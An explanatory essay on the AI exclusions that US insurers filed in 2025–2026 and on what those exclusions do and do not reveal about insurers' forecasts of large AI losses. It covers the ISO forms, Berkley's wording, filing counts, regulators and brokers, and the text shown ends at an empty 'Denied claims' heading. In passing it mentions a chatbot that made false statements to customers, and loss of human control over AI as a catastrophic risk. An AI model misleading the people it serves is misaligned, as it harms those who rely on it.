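# What AI insurance exclusions say about the risk of large AI losses

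## How does an insurer exclude a risk, and why would a forecaster care?

An AI exclusion is a clause in an insurance policy under which the insurer does not pay for losses involving artificial intelligence. In 2025, several large American insurers asked state regulators for permission to use such clauses in business policies. The Insurance Services Office (ISO) drafts the wording that most insurers of general business liability build on. In January 2026, it introduced optional exclusions for generative AI, which produces text, images or code (Lyons, 2026, *Arising Out of AI?*). A small specialist market sells AI cover separately.

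Whether an AI exclusion reveals an insurer's forecast depends on what the insurer has done and which kind of damage is in question. "Removing AI" from a policy can mean several different acts, some of which cost the insurer almost nothing. Some observers have nonetheless read the exclusions as a forecast, reasoning that insurers, who estimate losses for a living, would only want AI off their books if they expected it to do enormous damage.

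### One small firm's policy

A firm of a dozen people that makes stepladders might buy a commercial general liability policy, the standard US business policy for injury, property damage and advertising harm done to others. The contract usually lasts a year. The firm pays a premium of $8,000 (the figures here are invented), and the insurer promises to pay what the firm owes to people its ladders hurt, up to a limit of $1 million. If the year's claims total more than that, the firm pays the rest. An exclusion is a clause stating that the insurer will not pay for a named kind of loss. One standard exclusion is for harm that the firm meant to cause. An endorsement is a form that the insurer attaches to the policy to change its standard terms. Insurers usually add new exclusions by endorsement because attaching a page to a contract is easier than rewriting it.

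Now suppose the firm stops checking its welds by eye and installs a camera with an AI vision system. Lyons describes how a miscalibrated system can pass a whole defective run before any human notices, leading to thousands of identical claims instead of one bad unit. The ladders collapse, customers sue, and the firm turns to its insurer. The insurer wasn't thinking about AI when it issued the policy, so none of the $8,000 it charged was for the camera. But the policy covers injuries from the firm's products and has no clause about how the firm inspects them, so the insurer probably has to pay. This is silent coverage, which exists only because the policy neither includes nor excludes a risk by name.

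*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), whose contributors come from insurers, brokers, universities and AI companies, puts over 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents (systems that act with little human oversight) in silent coverage as of March 2026. General liability insurers "do not currently model, underwrite, or price AI risks", according to the reinsurance broker Lockton Re, quoted in *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington. Silent coverage does not guarantee payment, and a think tank has warned that it could leave claims in dispute (Rosanes, 2026, *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered*).

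If a policy does not mention a risk, the insurer can add an exclusion so that the policy does not cover it. The insurer can instead write affirmative cover, which names the risk and commits the insurer to paying for it, normally for more premium.

### Who decides

The ladder firm's insurer chooses which endorsements to attach, but it usually works from existing wording. ISO, which belongs to the data company Verisk, publishes wording that insurers may use. Verisk's *Frequently Asked Questions* explains that ISO is not an insurance company or a party to anyone's policy. *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*, an article from the independent insurance agents' association Big “I”, says that insurers asked for tools to deal with generative AI. ISO responded with optional forms, so an ISO exclusion shows that some insurers wanted the choice, but not what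 any particular insurer chose.

State regulators come next, and their requirements vary considerably. NAIC's *Form Filing Methods for Property/Casualty* (2024), a chart from the National Association of Insurance Commissioners, sorts the rules into three types. Under "prior approval", the state must approve a form before an insurer uses it, though many states treat a form as approved if they don't object within a set number of days (30 in New York). Under "file and use", the insurer must file the form before using it but needs no specific approval. Under "use and file", the insurer can start using the form and file it afterwards, within 10 days in Missouri and 15 in Tennessee for commercial insurance. South Dakota exempts commercial forms from filing.

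State regulators watch solvency and consumer protection, and CSIS notes that they do not generally direct which risks insurers take on. In April 2026, the news outlet The Information reported that state commissioners had approved more than 80 percent of insurers' requests to exclude AI damage. The commissioners permitted these exclusions, but they did not review AI itself or endorse anyone's view of how dangerous it is.

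Part of the market is mostly outside this process. A business that cannot find cover from an "admitted" insurer, one with a full state licence, can go through a broker to a surplus-lines insurer. NAIC's *Surplus Lines* (2025) puts this segment at $131 billion of premium in 2024, 12% of US property and casualty insurance, and says it specialises in new risks that have no loss history and that common actuarial methods price badly. An NAIC handbook adds that surplus-lines insurers are generally free of rate and form regulation, but if one fails, no state guaranty fund pays its customers' claims. State filings are therefore a poor guide to how many exclusions this segment uses. Big “I” observed that some surplus-lines insurers had already deployed AI exclusions when Verisk was still preparing to release its own.

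Insurers buy their own insurance from reinsurers, under contracts called treaties that cover a whole portfolio of policies. If the treaty excludes AI but the insurer's policies still cover it, the insurer bears the entire AI loss. An insurer may therefore exclude AI because of what its reinsurer believes or fears, regardless of what its own staff think of the risk.

Brokers, who buy insurance on behalf of businesses, oppose wide exclusions because they make clients unhappy. *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says* (Saini, 2026) reports that John Doyle, chief executive of the broker Marsh, said in October 2026 that a broad AI exclusion could create "real confusion and uncertainty". His colleague Nick Studer argued that where AI merely changes an existing risk, it will be impossible to separate AI from the other causes of a loss. In the ladder example,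 an insurer would have to decide whether the customer fell because of the camera or because of the weld. Doyle also described claim activity to date as very limited. Marsh is well placed to know, but having few claims so far is weak evidence about losses that would be rare and large.

### From draft to denied claim

An exclusion passes through four steps: someone drafts it, and an insurer then files it with a regulator, attaches it to a policy, and enforces it against a claim. News reports don't distinguish between these steps. Each step costs the insurer more than the one before, so it is better evidence of what the insurer believes.

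ISO routinely drafts policy language. It revised or introduced more than 795 policy forms in 2024, according to Verisk's *Core Lines 2024 Year In Review*. Joe Lam, the Verisk vice president who helped write the AI endorsements, told Insurance Journal in July 2026 that interest in them was high, but that interest is high whenever ISO introduces a new endorsement. He did not know how many insurers were adopting them.

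Filing an exclusion takes a little more effort, but the insurer may not have to do it itself. Verisk's *ISO's Policy Forms* (2019), a brochure, says ISO will submit forms to regulators on an insurer's behalf. Big "I"'s *Discover the Endorsement and Exclusions Filing Trends for 2026* (2026) describes an analysis of over 40,000 forms, on all sorts of subjects, that insurers filed between January 1 and April 21, 2026. An insurer can also file a form without using it. AIG, one of the largest American insurers, filed generative-AI exclusions but told the Financial Times that it "has no plans to implement them at this time", according to PYMNTS's *Insurers Uneasy About Covering Corporate AI Risks*. Filing gave AIG the option to use the exclusions later. Because filing takes little effort, getting that option is sensible even for a company that thinks it will probably never need it.

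Attaching the form is the first step that can lose an insurer revenue. When the ladder firm's policy comes up for renewal, the firm or its broker reads the new endorsement and may switch to a rival that offers the same cover without it. Alana McMullin, a lawyer who handles insurance disputes, told Insurance Journal that this market pressure gives insurers reason to hesitate, and that some may prefer to cover AI for an additional premium. An insurer that attaches the exclusion anyway accepts that it may lose business in order to be rid of the risk. But if its competitors all attach the same ISO form in the same season, it gives up little, because the customer can't get better cover elsewhere.

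When the firm claims for the collapsed ladders, the insurer refuses to pay and the firm takes it to court. ISO's definition of generative AI depends on "the ability to create content or responses", and lawyers could argue for a long time about whether a camera that passes or fails welds has that ability. The insurer has to pay legal fees, may lose the customer, and risks a ruling that narrows the clause in every other policy it has sold. As of July 2026, McMullin said, no bellwether case indicated how courts would read the exclusions. Because enforcing an exclusion brings these expenses and risks, it is good evidence that the insurer meant what it wrote. But this evidence of the insurer's forecast arrives only after the loss has happened.

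### What a refusal can reveal

A revealed forecast is a belief about future losses that an observer infers from an insurer's actions rather than its statements. Such forecasts deserve attention because an insurer has much more to lose from being wrong about AI than a commentator does. If it charges too little for AI coverage, it loses money on claims, and if it turns away good business, it loses the premium to a competitor. Trout and colleagues similarly contrast insurers, who bear the financial consequences of their coverage decisions, with firms that audit AI systems for a fee and have much less at stake.

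But insurers can have money at stake without knowing much about the risk. The Lloyd's Market Association surveyed 144 participants in the London market in mid-2025 and found that their answers rested on "views and opinions rather than data in most cases", a finding CSIS reproduces. Trout and colleagues also point to a mismatch between two other surveys. Nearly half of the Lloyd's underwriters in one thought their policyholders managed AI risk adequately, while only one in five businesses in the other reported a mature way of governing autonomous agents. The two surveys covered different people and different questions, so the gap is suggestive at most. Still, insurers don't seem to have private data on AI losses.

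The other difficulty is arithmetic. Suppose the insurer puts the probability of a full-limit AI loss at the ladder firm this year at *p*, and the limit is *L*. The expected loss is then *pL*. On top of it the insurer needs a loading, *c*, the part of the premium that pays for capital, expenses and uncertainty. If the most the firm would pay for the AI part of its cover is *W*, the insurer refuses whenever

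*pL + c > W*.

Let *L* be $1 million and *W* be $2,000. An insurer that puts *p* at 1% expects to lose $10,000 and refuses, whatever its loading. A second insurer puts *p* at 0.1% and expects to lose $1,000, but it has so little data that it isn't sure of the 0.1%, and it wants a loading of $1,500. It needs $2,500 and refuses too. The two disagree tenfold about the risk and attach the same endorsement. An observer who sees only the endorsement learns that *pL + c* exceeds what the customer would pay, and cannot tell how much of the sum is *p*. (Why *c* might be large when *p* is small is a subject of its own.)

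A price is more informative. An insurer that sells the cover for $2,000 and hopes to profit must expect to lose less than $2,000, which puts its *p* below 0.2%. For this reason, some writers have proposed catastrophe bonds as a way to find out how investors judge extreme AI risk. Investors in these bonds earn a high return but lose some or all of their money if a specified disaster happens. Trout and colleagues are doubtful because someone still has to do the expensive work of assessing the risk before issuing the bond, and investors know far less about the systems than the AI companies do. Even in cyber insurance, these bonds make up only about 0.5% of the market.

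### Three meanings of "AI tail risk"

Tail risk is the chance of a loss far larger than usual. People who say that insurers fear AI's tail risk may mean any of three things, and an exclusion is better evidence for some of them than for others.

The exclusions may simply reflect concern about many lawsuits. Cumulative US lawsuits over generative AI grew 978% between 2021 and 2025, according to figures in CSIS, presumably from a small base. The sums involved range from the 812 Canadian dollars that Air Canada lost over its chatbot's false statements to the $1.5 billion that the AI company Anthropic agreed to pay in a copyright settlement. Most such cases are separate events with separate causes, which insurers routinely handle once they have enough claims to learn from. Apart from the occasional very large award, these cases mostly raise average losses and add little to the risk of extreme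 ones.

Or they may mean one failure that reaches thousands of policies at once, which insurers call accumulation risk. The ladder firm's bad batch costs the insurer at most the $1 million limit, however many people it injures. But suppose the same vendor supplied the same vision system to 3,000 factories, all covered by one insurer, and each factory has a one-in-a-thousand chance per year of a full-limit loss. The insurer's expected cost is $3 million a year, whether or not the failures are independent. If they are independent, it gets about three claims in an average year and more than ten less than once in three thousand years. If they all come from one shared fault, it gets no claims in most years but has a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of a $3 billion bill. Kevin Kalinich of the broker Aon was describing this risk when he said that insurers cannot afford a mistake by an AI provider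 that "ends up as 1,000 or 10,000 losses". The worry has a basis, since Trout and colleagues report that three companies supply the underlying models for over 80% of AI deployments.

The third possibility is a catastrophe for society, such as the collapse of critical infrastructure, an AI-assisted biological attack, or the loss of human control over advanced AI. Trout and colleagues call these societal-scale risks and set the threshold at roughly $50 billion of losses. Insurers call a loss "catastrophic" once it reaches hundreds of millions of dollars, whereas people in AI policy often reserve the word for the societal scale. Readers who confuse the two meanings in a headline about insurers and AI catastrophe can misjudge the size of the loss by a factor of a hundred or more.

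A forecaster can learn very little about this last group from exclusions. Policy limits cap an insurer's losses, and beyond those limits its capital does, because a bankrupt company loses nothing more if the damage doubles. The insurer therefore has no commercial reason to distinguish a $500 billion disaster from the end of civilisation. Even an insurer that privately put the chance of civilisation ending at ten percent would gain nothing by excluding it, because nobody would be left to make a claim.

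## Which AI losses do the new exclusions remove?

The new exclusions remove coverage for small AI losses as well as large ones. Under the broadest ISO form, an insurer can refuse to pay for even a single injured customer or defamatory advertisement if the harm arose out of generative AI. This breadth matters to a forecaster because an insurer worried only about a rare disaster could have asked for a narrower exclusion.

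### The ISO forms

A commercial general liability policy has two main parts. Coverage A pays for bodily injury and property damage. Coverage B pays for "personal and advertising injury", which means wrongs such as defamation, invasion of privacy and copying someone's advertising idea. PropertyCasualty360 (2025) reproduces the text of ISO's three generative-AI exclusions. One, CG 40 47, excludes harm "arising out of" generative AI from both parts of the policy. Another, CG 40 48, excludes it from Coverage B alone, so the insurer still pays for bodily injury and property damage.

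CG 35 08 excludes AI-related injury and damage from the Products/Completed Operations Liability Coverage Part, a separate contract that covers harm from goods a business has sold or jobs it has finished. It doesn't change the ordinary general liability policy, which already covers finished work under Coverage A. *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* (Rosanes, 2026) is therefore slightly misleading when it describes the coverage part as the coverage a contractor relies on after a job closes. An insurer that wants to exclude AI-related injuries from finished work in an ordinary policy has to write its own form or use CG 40 47, which also excludes AI-related injuries that happen during the work.

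ISO defines generative AI as a "machine-based learning system or model" that has learned from data and can create content or responses, such as text, images, audio, video or code. Verisk took the definition from government sources and the NAIC, according to Big "I". The definition depends on what a system can do, not on how the business used it. A clerk who asks a chatbot only to add up figures is still using generative AI, because the chatbot can also create text. An older program that predicts when a machine will break down probably falls outside the definition, while the ladder firm's weld camera is harder to classify.

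The phrase "arising out of" widens the exclusion further. Many American courts have read it to cover any loss that would not have happened without the named thing, even if something else was the main cause. ISO's wording also doesn't specify whose AI it was or require that anyone misused it. The law firm Lathrop GPM warns that the exclusion may apply even if the use of AI was incidental or the business relied on another company's tool.

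### Berkley's "absolute" exclusion and other insurers' wording

W.R. Berkley, a large American insurer, went further in 2025 with an exclusion it called "absolute". It wrote the exclusion for three kinds of policy. Directors' and officers' cover pays when shareholders or others sue a company's leaders over how they ran it. Professional liability cover, also called errors and omissions, pays for mistakes in professional work. Fiduciary cover protects people who manage employee benefit plans.

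Berkley's exclusion, printed in full in National Law Review's *The Continued Proliferation of AI Exclusions*, removes coverage for claims arising from "any actual or alleged use, deployment, or development" of AI "by any person or entity". Because of the word "alleged", an accusation that the insured company used AI could be enough to exclude a claim. The AI need not be the company's own. Berkley's examples include failing to notice that a third party's message was AI-generated, training staff badly in the use of AI, and making promises through a customer-service chatbot.

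Another part of the exclusion removes cover for claims over what a company has said about AI, including its assessment of the threat from competitors' AI. A company that has never used AI could therefore lose cover for a lawsuit alleging that it played down the threat from rivals that do. The National Law Review article predicts that Berkley will first use the exclusion against "AI washing" suits, in which shareholders accuse a company of exaggerating its AI capabilities.

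Berkley's definition of AI is also wider than ISO's. It covers any machine-based system that "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs" such as predictions, recommendations or decisions. This is nearly word for word the OECD's definition, and the weld camera fits it easily. Read literally, the definition could include software that companies have used for years, according to Policyholder Pulse's *AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies*. Harrington (2026), in *AI Exclusions*, suggests imagining Berkley's text with "a computer or computers" in place of "artificial intelligence". That exclusion would make the policy nearly useless, and he expects the real one to have the same effect as AI spreads.

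Hamilton, another insurer, excludes only generative AI, but the link between the AI and the claim can be even looser, because the exclusion applies to claims "in any way involving" it. Its definition names ChatGPT, Bard, Midjourney and DALL-E as examples. Google renamed Bard in early 2024, which shows how quickly such lists go out of date.

Less is known about the wording of some of the largest insurers' exclusions. Harrington lists AIG and Great American among the companies with AI restrictions but quotes neither. Rosanes (2026) reports in *ISO's generative AI exclusion is already on thousands of CGL policies* that by April 2026, AIG, Berkley, Chubb, Travelers and Berkshire Hathaway had each filed either the ISO forms or their own equivalents. This leaves the scope of some of these exclusions unclear, since an equivalent could be as narrow as CG 40 48 or as wide as Berkley's. Leung, Zhang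 and colleagues (2026) compared 55 AI threats with 26 insurance products and exclusions in *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk*, but had to rely on press summaries for several insurers because state filings are not always public.

In July 2026, Verisk confirmed that it was also drafting exclusions for AI agents, or "agentic AI". The three existing ISO forms don't mention agents. But most agents run on language models, which can write text and code, so CG 40 47 probably applies to them already. A separate form might let an insurer exclude agents while still covering a chatbot's mistakes. In September, Verisk warned that agents could create a new silent exposure. Insurers might not recognise that a cyber event had caused a loss, according to Intelligent Insurer's *AI agents could create an ‘invisible cyber’ challenge for insurers* (2026). That would weaken any agentic exclusion, since an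 insurer can't invoke one if it doesn't know that an agent was involved.

### One estimate and one injury

Suppose a contractor asks a chatbot for a cost estimate and a list of materials for a wooden deck. The crew builds the deck without using AI again. A year later, the deck collapses and a guest breaks her leg. The deck might have collapsed because the chatbot listed beams that were too thin and the crew bought them, or because a carpenter forgot some bolts even though the list was fine.

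Rosanes cites a survey of more than 1,000 industry leaders by the software company ServiceTitan, in which cost estimating was contractors' most common use of AI, at 24%. The table shows the likely result under each wording, assuming the policy would otherwise have paid.

| Wording | The chatbot listed thin beams | The carpenter forgot bolts |
|---|---|---|
| CG 40 47 | Excluded | Disputed, but probably covered |
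| CG 40 48 | Covered | Covered |
| CG 35 08, on a separate policy for finished work | Excluded | Disputed, but probably covered |
| Berkley's exclusion, on a professional policy | Excluded | Disputed, with wording that helps the insurer |
| Hamilton's exclusion | Excluded | Disputed, with wording that helps the insurer |

CG 40 48 makes no difference because a broken leg is not an advertising injury. It would matter if the contractor had used the chatbot to write a flyer that defamed a competitor. Berkley's exclusion matters only if the contractor also does design work and has professional cover that pays for injuries from bad design. Directors' and officers' policies normally exclude bodily injury anyway.

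In the version with the missing bolts, the insurer could correctly argue that there would have been no job without the estimate and no injury without the job, but the same reasoning would make the injury "arise out of" the contractor's telephone. Matt Levin of Trades Coverage, the insurance marketplace whose review of filings Rosanes reports, gives a narrower condition: "If that work contributes to a later claim, the exclusion could apply". On his reading, the exclusion could apply in the version with the thin beams but not in the one with the missing bolts. Hamilton's wording, "in any way involving", gives the insurer a better chance in the missing-bolts version because the job involved an estimate written by a chatbot.

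Even in the clear case, the loss is one broken leg. Contractors caused injuries like this long before chatbots existed, and insurers have plenty of data on what such injuries cost. The contractor can't easily buy the excluded cover elsewhere, since Trades Coverage found no fully licensed insurer selling a standalone product that replaces it.

### Does the breadth reveal what insurers fear?

An insurer worried only about mass failures could exclude those and still cover individual losses. Chubb seems to have done so. According to Harrington, it covers some AI-related losses but excludes incidents that cause "widespread" losses simultaneously. Under such a clause, the guest's broken leg would stay covered unless the same fault made many decks collapse at once.

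The insurer could also cap what it pays for AI. QBE, an Australian insurer, pays at most 2.5% of the policy limit for fines under the European Union's AI Act. Suppose an insurer applied the same percentage to all AI losses at the 3,000 factories that shared a faulty vision system in the earlier example. Each policy would pay at most $25,000 instead of $1 million, and the total would fall from $3 billion to $75 million. The insurer would still pay many everyday claims in full.

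ISO and Berkley did neither. On the face of it, this suggests that ISO's insurer customers and Berkley itself wanted to avoid ordinary AI claims as well as extraordinary ones. Such claims are unfamiliar, and insurers did not account for them when setting premiums.

But a total exclusion may be the easiest way to get rid of accumulation, because the claims in a mass failure would look like everyday claims. When the insurer receives the first claim for a collapsed deck, nobody knows whether it is an isolated case or the first of thousands. Under a clause about widespread losses, the insurer would have to decide how many cases count as widespread, prove that they share a cause, and perhaps recover money it had already paid, all of which a total exclusion avoids.

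The reply works well against the widespread-loss clause but less well against the cap, which applies to each policy without proof of a shared cause. A cap still leaves the insurer with legal bills, because a standard general liability policy also requires it to defend its customer in court, and those costs usually don't count toward the limit. If each of the 3,000 suits cost $50,000 to defend, the legal bills would be $150 million, twice the capped payments. The total would still be $225 million instead of more than $3 billion. An insurer concerned mainly about accumulation could therefore use a cap to remove more than nine-tenths of the loss and keep selling everyday cover.

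Some details of the drafting also fit poorly with a fear of mass failure. An insurer that dreaded thousands of simultaneous injuries would have no use for CG 40 48, which leaves injuries in the policy. And ISO's definition covers only generative AI, so it may well miss the factories' shared vision system. Berkley's exclusion for statements about AI concerns what each company told its own investors, which is not a technical failure that could spread from one company to another. (A crash in AI shares could bring many such lawsuits at once, so even there some accumulation is possible.)

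But ISO may write all its exclusions this broadly. In the same filing, it introduced exclusions for assault or battery and for human trafficking. Both use "arising out of", and neither depends on the size of the loss. An assault can't cause claims on thousands of policies at once, yet ISO still wrote a total exclusion for it. The AI exclusion is in some respects the least thorough of the three, because only the other two expressly include alleged acts and negligence in hiring, training and supervision. Total exclusions therefore seem normal for ISO, so the AI exclusion's breadth is weak evidence of any particular fear about AI. Berkley's text is better evidence because Berkley wrote it specially and listed the claims it had in mind, most of which are ordinary lawsuits.

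Some observers infer much more from the exclusions. Autonomous Intelligence's *The Underwriters Already Voted*, a newsletter article from August 2026, treats them as "an intelligence product" that reveals what insurers' analysts found. It gives four reasons to exclude a risk and argues that all four apply to agentic AI: no ceiling on a single loss, causes that nobody can trace, failures that hit many customers at once, and too little history to set a price.

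The first two reasons are hard to reconcile with the policies. A policy's limit already caps the insurer's loss on any one customer, so the insurer doesn't need an exclusion for that. And if nobody can trace the cause of a loss, an AI exclusion is not much help, because American courts normally require the insurer to prove that an exclusion applies. The other two reasons are plausible, but an insurer could attach the same form for either one.

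An insurer may also exclude more than it needs to, expecting to restore some of the cover in negotiation. Harrington expects the main effect of the exclusions to be that insurers first exclude AI and then sell limited cover for specified uses. Joe Lam of Verisk gave Insurance Journal a related reason for having exclusions at all, which is that without them underwriters "might just walk away from the risk". He meant that excluding AI lets an insurer keep covering the rest of the business.

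### How courts may narrow the exclusions

Courts ultimately decide which losses an exclusion removes, and the law firm Haynes Boone describes the AI exclusions as "new and untested". Most published legal commentary comes from firms that represent policyholders, so it leans towards the view that losses are covered. But these firms' arguments rest on rules that courts have long applied to other exclusions, and some of the arguments look strong.

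American courts generally interpret exclusions narrowly and resolve unclear wording against the insurer that wrote it. Jones Day's *“A-Eye” on Coverage* applies this to claims in which AI played only an incidental part. It also advises businesses to ask for an exception for incidental use before they sign, a sensible precaution that may mean the firm would rather not rely on the courts. Policyholder Pulse adds that courts have found coverage where the injury could have happened without the excluded conduct, which would help the contractor whose carpenter forgot the bolts.

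Many lawsuits will combine AI claims with other claims. The injured guest might accuse the contractor of trusting a chatbot and also of hiring an untrained carpenter. In general, if any part of a lawsuit might be covered, the insurer has to defend all of it. An insurer with an AI exclusion could therefore have to pay to defend the AI claim if the lawsuit also includes the claim about the carpenter.

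Fenwick's *The End of ‘Silent AI’?* identifies a disagreement over whether coverage should depend on the technology or on the legal nature of the claim. Coverage usually depends on the claim. If a hiring tool discriminates against older applicants, employment cover applies whether the tool was an AI system or a spreadsheet. The new exclusions are defined by technology instead, so they can apply to several types of claim. Fenwick expects much to depend on how plaintiffs word their complaints, and a plaintiff who wants to collect from an insurer has a good reason not to mention AI.

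Insurers' main difficulty may be that AI exclusions remove more coverage as businesses use more AI. Courts have often refused to enforce an exclusion that would "swallow" the coverage a customer paid for. Few losses fell under "arising out of" AI when few businesses used it, but if a firm uses AI for scheduling, purchasing, design and correspondence, the phrase could cover nearly every loss the firm has. Policyholder Pulse says this argument against enforcement is especially strong for technology companies, because an exclusion could leave their main line of business uninsured. The argument seems stronger against Berkley's exclusion than against ISO's, because Berkley's definition is wider and includes AI used by anyone.

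An AI exclusion may help customers whose policies predate it. Many general liability policies cover injuries that happen during the policy year, even if the claim arrives much later. A business facing a claim under its 2023 policy can ask why the insurer needed an AI exclusion in 2026 if the older wording never covered AI. Both sides can cite the commentary in PropertyCasualty360. It describes the ISO endorsements as clarifying that general liability policies were never written with generative AI in mind, but it also says that attaching one will "generally result in a reduction of coverage".

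Alana McMullin, the Lathrop GPM lawyer who spoke to Insurance Journal, expects the first court disputes to be over directors' and officers' and professional policies, where companies already face suits over what they told shareholders about AI. Courts would then interpret Berkley's wording before ISO's. A ruling on whether a company's optimistic remarks to investors "arise out of" AI might not do much to settle a claim over a collapsed deck.

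## How many insurers have adopted the exclusions, and do they use them?

More than 60 insurers filed AI exclusions with American regulators in 2026, according to CSIS, but there is no public count of the policies that carry one. Filing and approval are fairly well documented, but they cost an insurer little. A forecaster could learn much more from whether insurers attach the exclusions to policies or refuse claims under them, and there is hardly any information on either.

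### What the filing counts measure

The largest count comes from Trades Coverage, the insurance marketplace whose review Rosanes describes. By July 31, 2026, it had found 4,078 state-level records of generative-AI exclusions across 49 states and the District of Columbia, up from none in mid-2025. The earlier count of zero is unsurprising, because ISO published its six forms only in July 2025 and insurers began filing them a month later.

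One decision by an insurance group can produce many records, because a group that wants an exclusion nationwide has to deal with each state separately, and often with each kind of policy too. Suppose a group decides to exclude generative AI from its general liability policies and its umbrella policies, which pay once a business has used up the limit of its ordinary policy. Filing both exclusions in 49 states and the District of Columbia would create 100 records. Forty-one such groups would account for Trades Coverage's entire count.

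Real groups are less uniform, since some operate in only a few states and some own several insurance companies that file separately. The "more than 60" insurers in CSIS may therefore include several subsidiaries of one group, so the number of independent decisions could be well below 60.

A few companies also do most of the filing. Insuraviews, a firm that tracks insurers' filings, analysed those made between January 1 and April 21, 2026. According to Big “I”, it found that seven insurers made over 60% of the generative-AI exclusion filings, and that Liberty Mutual and AXA alone made almost 28%. Trades Coverage's monthly count peaked at 413 filings in February. If the same shares applied, Liberty Mutual and AXA made about 115 of them. Neither is among the eight groups that CSIS names as active filers, so the insurers in the news are not necessarily the ones filing most.

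Insuraviews' presenters saw this pattern as a sign of "coordinated form development and ISO influence rather than independent market innovation". Insurers could produce the same pattern without a pact if they all took their text from ISO. Either way, the filings would be weaker evidence about AI risk than if 40 insurers had each studied AI and concluded that it was too dangerous to cover. If they filed a form because ISO had just offered it, the fortieth filing adds very little evidence to the first.

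### Are insurers most worried about the largest claims?

About 40% of the AI exclusions in Insuraviews' data were for umbrella and excess policies. Since these policies pay only when a loss exceeds the limit of the policy underneath, an insurer that excludes AI from them is avoiding large claims in particular. This looks like the best evidence in the filings that insurers fear large AI losses.

But insurers seem to have put AI exclusions in the same types of policy as exclusions generally. Insuraviews' breakdown by type of policy adds up to about 13,900 exclusion filings on all subjects, of which 5,498, also about 40%, were for umbrella and excess policies. For exclusions of human trafficking claims, the share was more than half.

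Insurers were also excluding many other risks, including war, cyberattacks and PFAS, a group of long-lasting industrial chemicals. In less than four months, they filed roughly 15,000 exclusions, about twice the number of coverage extensions. The presenters described an industry in a "protection-first mode", so some of the AI filings may reflect a cautious year in which insurers would have excluded any new risk.

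### What regulators approved

States granted more than 80% of insurers' requests to drop AI coverage, according to The Information's *Berkshire Hathaway, Chubb Win Approval to Drop AI Insurance Coverage*. PYMNTS's *Big Insurance Backs Away From AI Risk and Startups Rush In* adds that Travelers was the third large insurer involved, and that Florida, Connecticut and Maryland approved the most requests. Those three states may have received more requests than others.

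Insuraviews found a much lower approval rate, just over 41%, but a disapproval rate of less than 1%. Nearly three-fifths of its filings had neither outcome. Some were probably awaiting a decision, and others were probably in states where an insurer can use a form without formal approval. Counting only the filings that regulators had decided, the approval rate would be about 98%. The Information may have reported a different figure because it treated undecided requests differently or covered different insurers, but both sources suggest that regulators rarely reject these filings.

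One of the presenters was surprised that regulators rejected so few, since they usually reject new kinds of exclusion more often. The reasons they gave for the few rejections were overly broad wording, missing definitions of generative AI, conflicts with state AI laws, and clauses that removed the insurer's duty to defend its customer in court. These objections concern drafting and fairness, and a regulator could raise them whether or not AI was dangerous.

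### From "in force" to attached

Of Trades Coverage's 4,078 records, 2,369 were in force by the end of July. "In force" means that the insurer may now attach the exclusion to policies in that state, not that it has done so. One record could correspond to no policies, if the insurer never uses the form, or to tens of thousands. In September, an article by Rosanes ran under a headline saying that ISO's exclusion was "already on thousands of CGL policies". That may well be true, but the article's figure was the same 2,369 records, which don't show how many policies carry the exclusion.

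Two other large numbers could also be mistaken for evidence that insurers have widely adopted the exclusions. PYMNTS cites an estimate that roughly 82% of US property and casualty policies are based on ISO forms, but that figure refers to ISO's standard wording, to which an insurer may or may not add an AI exclusion. CSIS reproduces a table from the Geneva Association, an insurance industry think tank, that compares 14 AI risks with eight kinds of business insurance and marks 90 of the 112 combinations "Excluded". CSIS calls the table "the visualization of the retreat", but it dates from October 2025, before the ISO exclusions took effect, and different kinds of policy have always covered different risks. For example, an employment policy can pay for discrimination by an AI hiring tool, while a product liability policy normally doesn't cover discrimination by either an AI tool or a human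 manager.

Insurers' statements about their own plans suggest limited use, at least at first. AIG told Illinois regulators that generative AI was a "wide-ranging technology" and that claims would "likely increase over time", but also said it had no plans to use its exclusions. These statements are compatible because filing the exclusions only gave AIG the option to use them. AIG's prediction was about the number of claims, and it could come true without any single loss being large. The Decoder's *Major insurers seek to exclude AI-related risks from corporate policies* describes AIG, Great American and W.R. Berkley as warning of billions of dollars in claims, but many ordinary lawsuits could add up to that.

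Ropes & Gray's *Old policies for new technology* notes that several insurers, like AIG, have said publicly that they have no current plans to use the exclusions they filed. These statements are somewhat weak evidence of what the insurers will do, because announcing that they would exclude AI everywhere would annoy their brokers and customers, while saying they have no current plans commits them to nothing.

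Many insurers may use the exclusions selectively. Big “I” says underwriters treat an approved form as a tool to apply case by case, perhaps only to high-risk customers. An insurer might add CG 40 47 to the policy of a company that sells medical chatbots and leave it off a bakery's. Data on those choices would be more useful to a forecaster than any count of filings, because they would show which uses of AI the insurer considers dangerous. Nobody seems to have published such data. Verisk told Big “I” before the launch that it expected insurers to roll the exclusions out quickly, but in July 2026 Verisk vice president Joe Lam still didn't know how many were doing so.

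Timing may explain part of the gap. Many business policies renew on January 1. The ISO exclusions became available on that date in 2026, but filings peaked in February, so many insurers will get their first chance to attach the exclusions to those policies in January 2027. CSIS thinks the next round of renewals could be the first in which AI exclusions are normal. Alana McMullin, the lawyer who spoke to Insurance Journal, also expects rapid adoption of "some version of an AI exclusion" in most types of coverage, although she said it was not yet clear what each insurer would do.

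### Resistance from brokers

Brokers could slow the adoption of exclusions. John Doyle, chief executive of the broker Marsh, objected to broad exclusions in October 2026 while speaking to financial analysts after the company's quarterly results. "We are not trying to poke insurers," he said, according to Saini. He wanted a discussion of how AI might change existing risks and how those risks could accumulate. So Marsh takes the possibility of many simultaneous losses seriously, even though it opposes broad exclusions.

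Nick Studer, who runs Marsh's risk business, divided AI risks into those that develop from existing risks and those that expose gaps in existing insurance. He was open to a third category, risks unique to AI, but was not certain it existed. If he is right, most AI losses will resemble losses that insurers already cover, and excluding them would take away protection that customers thought they had bought.

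Marsh's clients dislike the exclusions, so Marsh would probably object to them even if AI were very dangerous. Its objection is therefore weak evidence about the risk. It is better evidence that insurers will use the exclusions, because Doyle would have had little reason to discuss broad exclusions with analysts if he thought insurers wouldn't apply them.

Brokers also have some bargaining power at the moment. Big "I" describes the insurance market as softening, meaning insurers are competing harder for customers. A large company with a good broker can threaten to move its business if an insurer insists on the exclusion. A small contractor has less leverage and may not notice the exclusion at all. If the exclusions spread, they may appear first on small firms' policies because those firms have less bargaining power, not because they use AI more dangerously.

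### Denied claims

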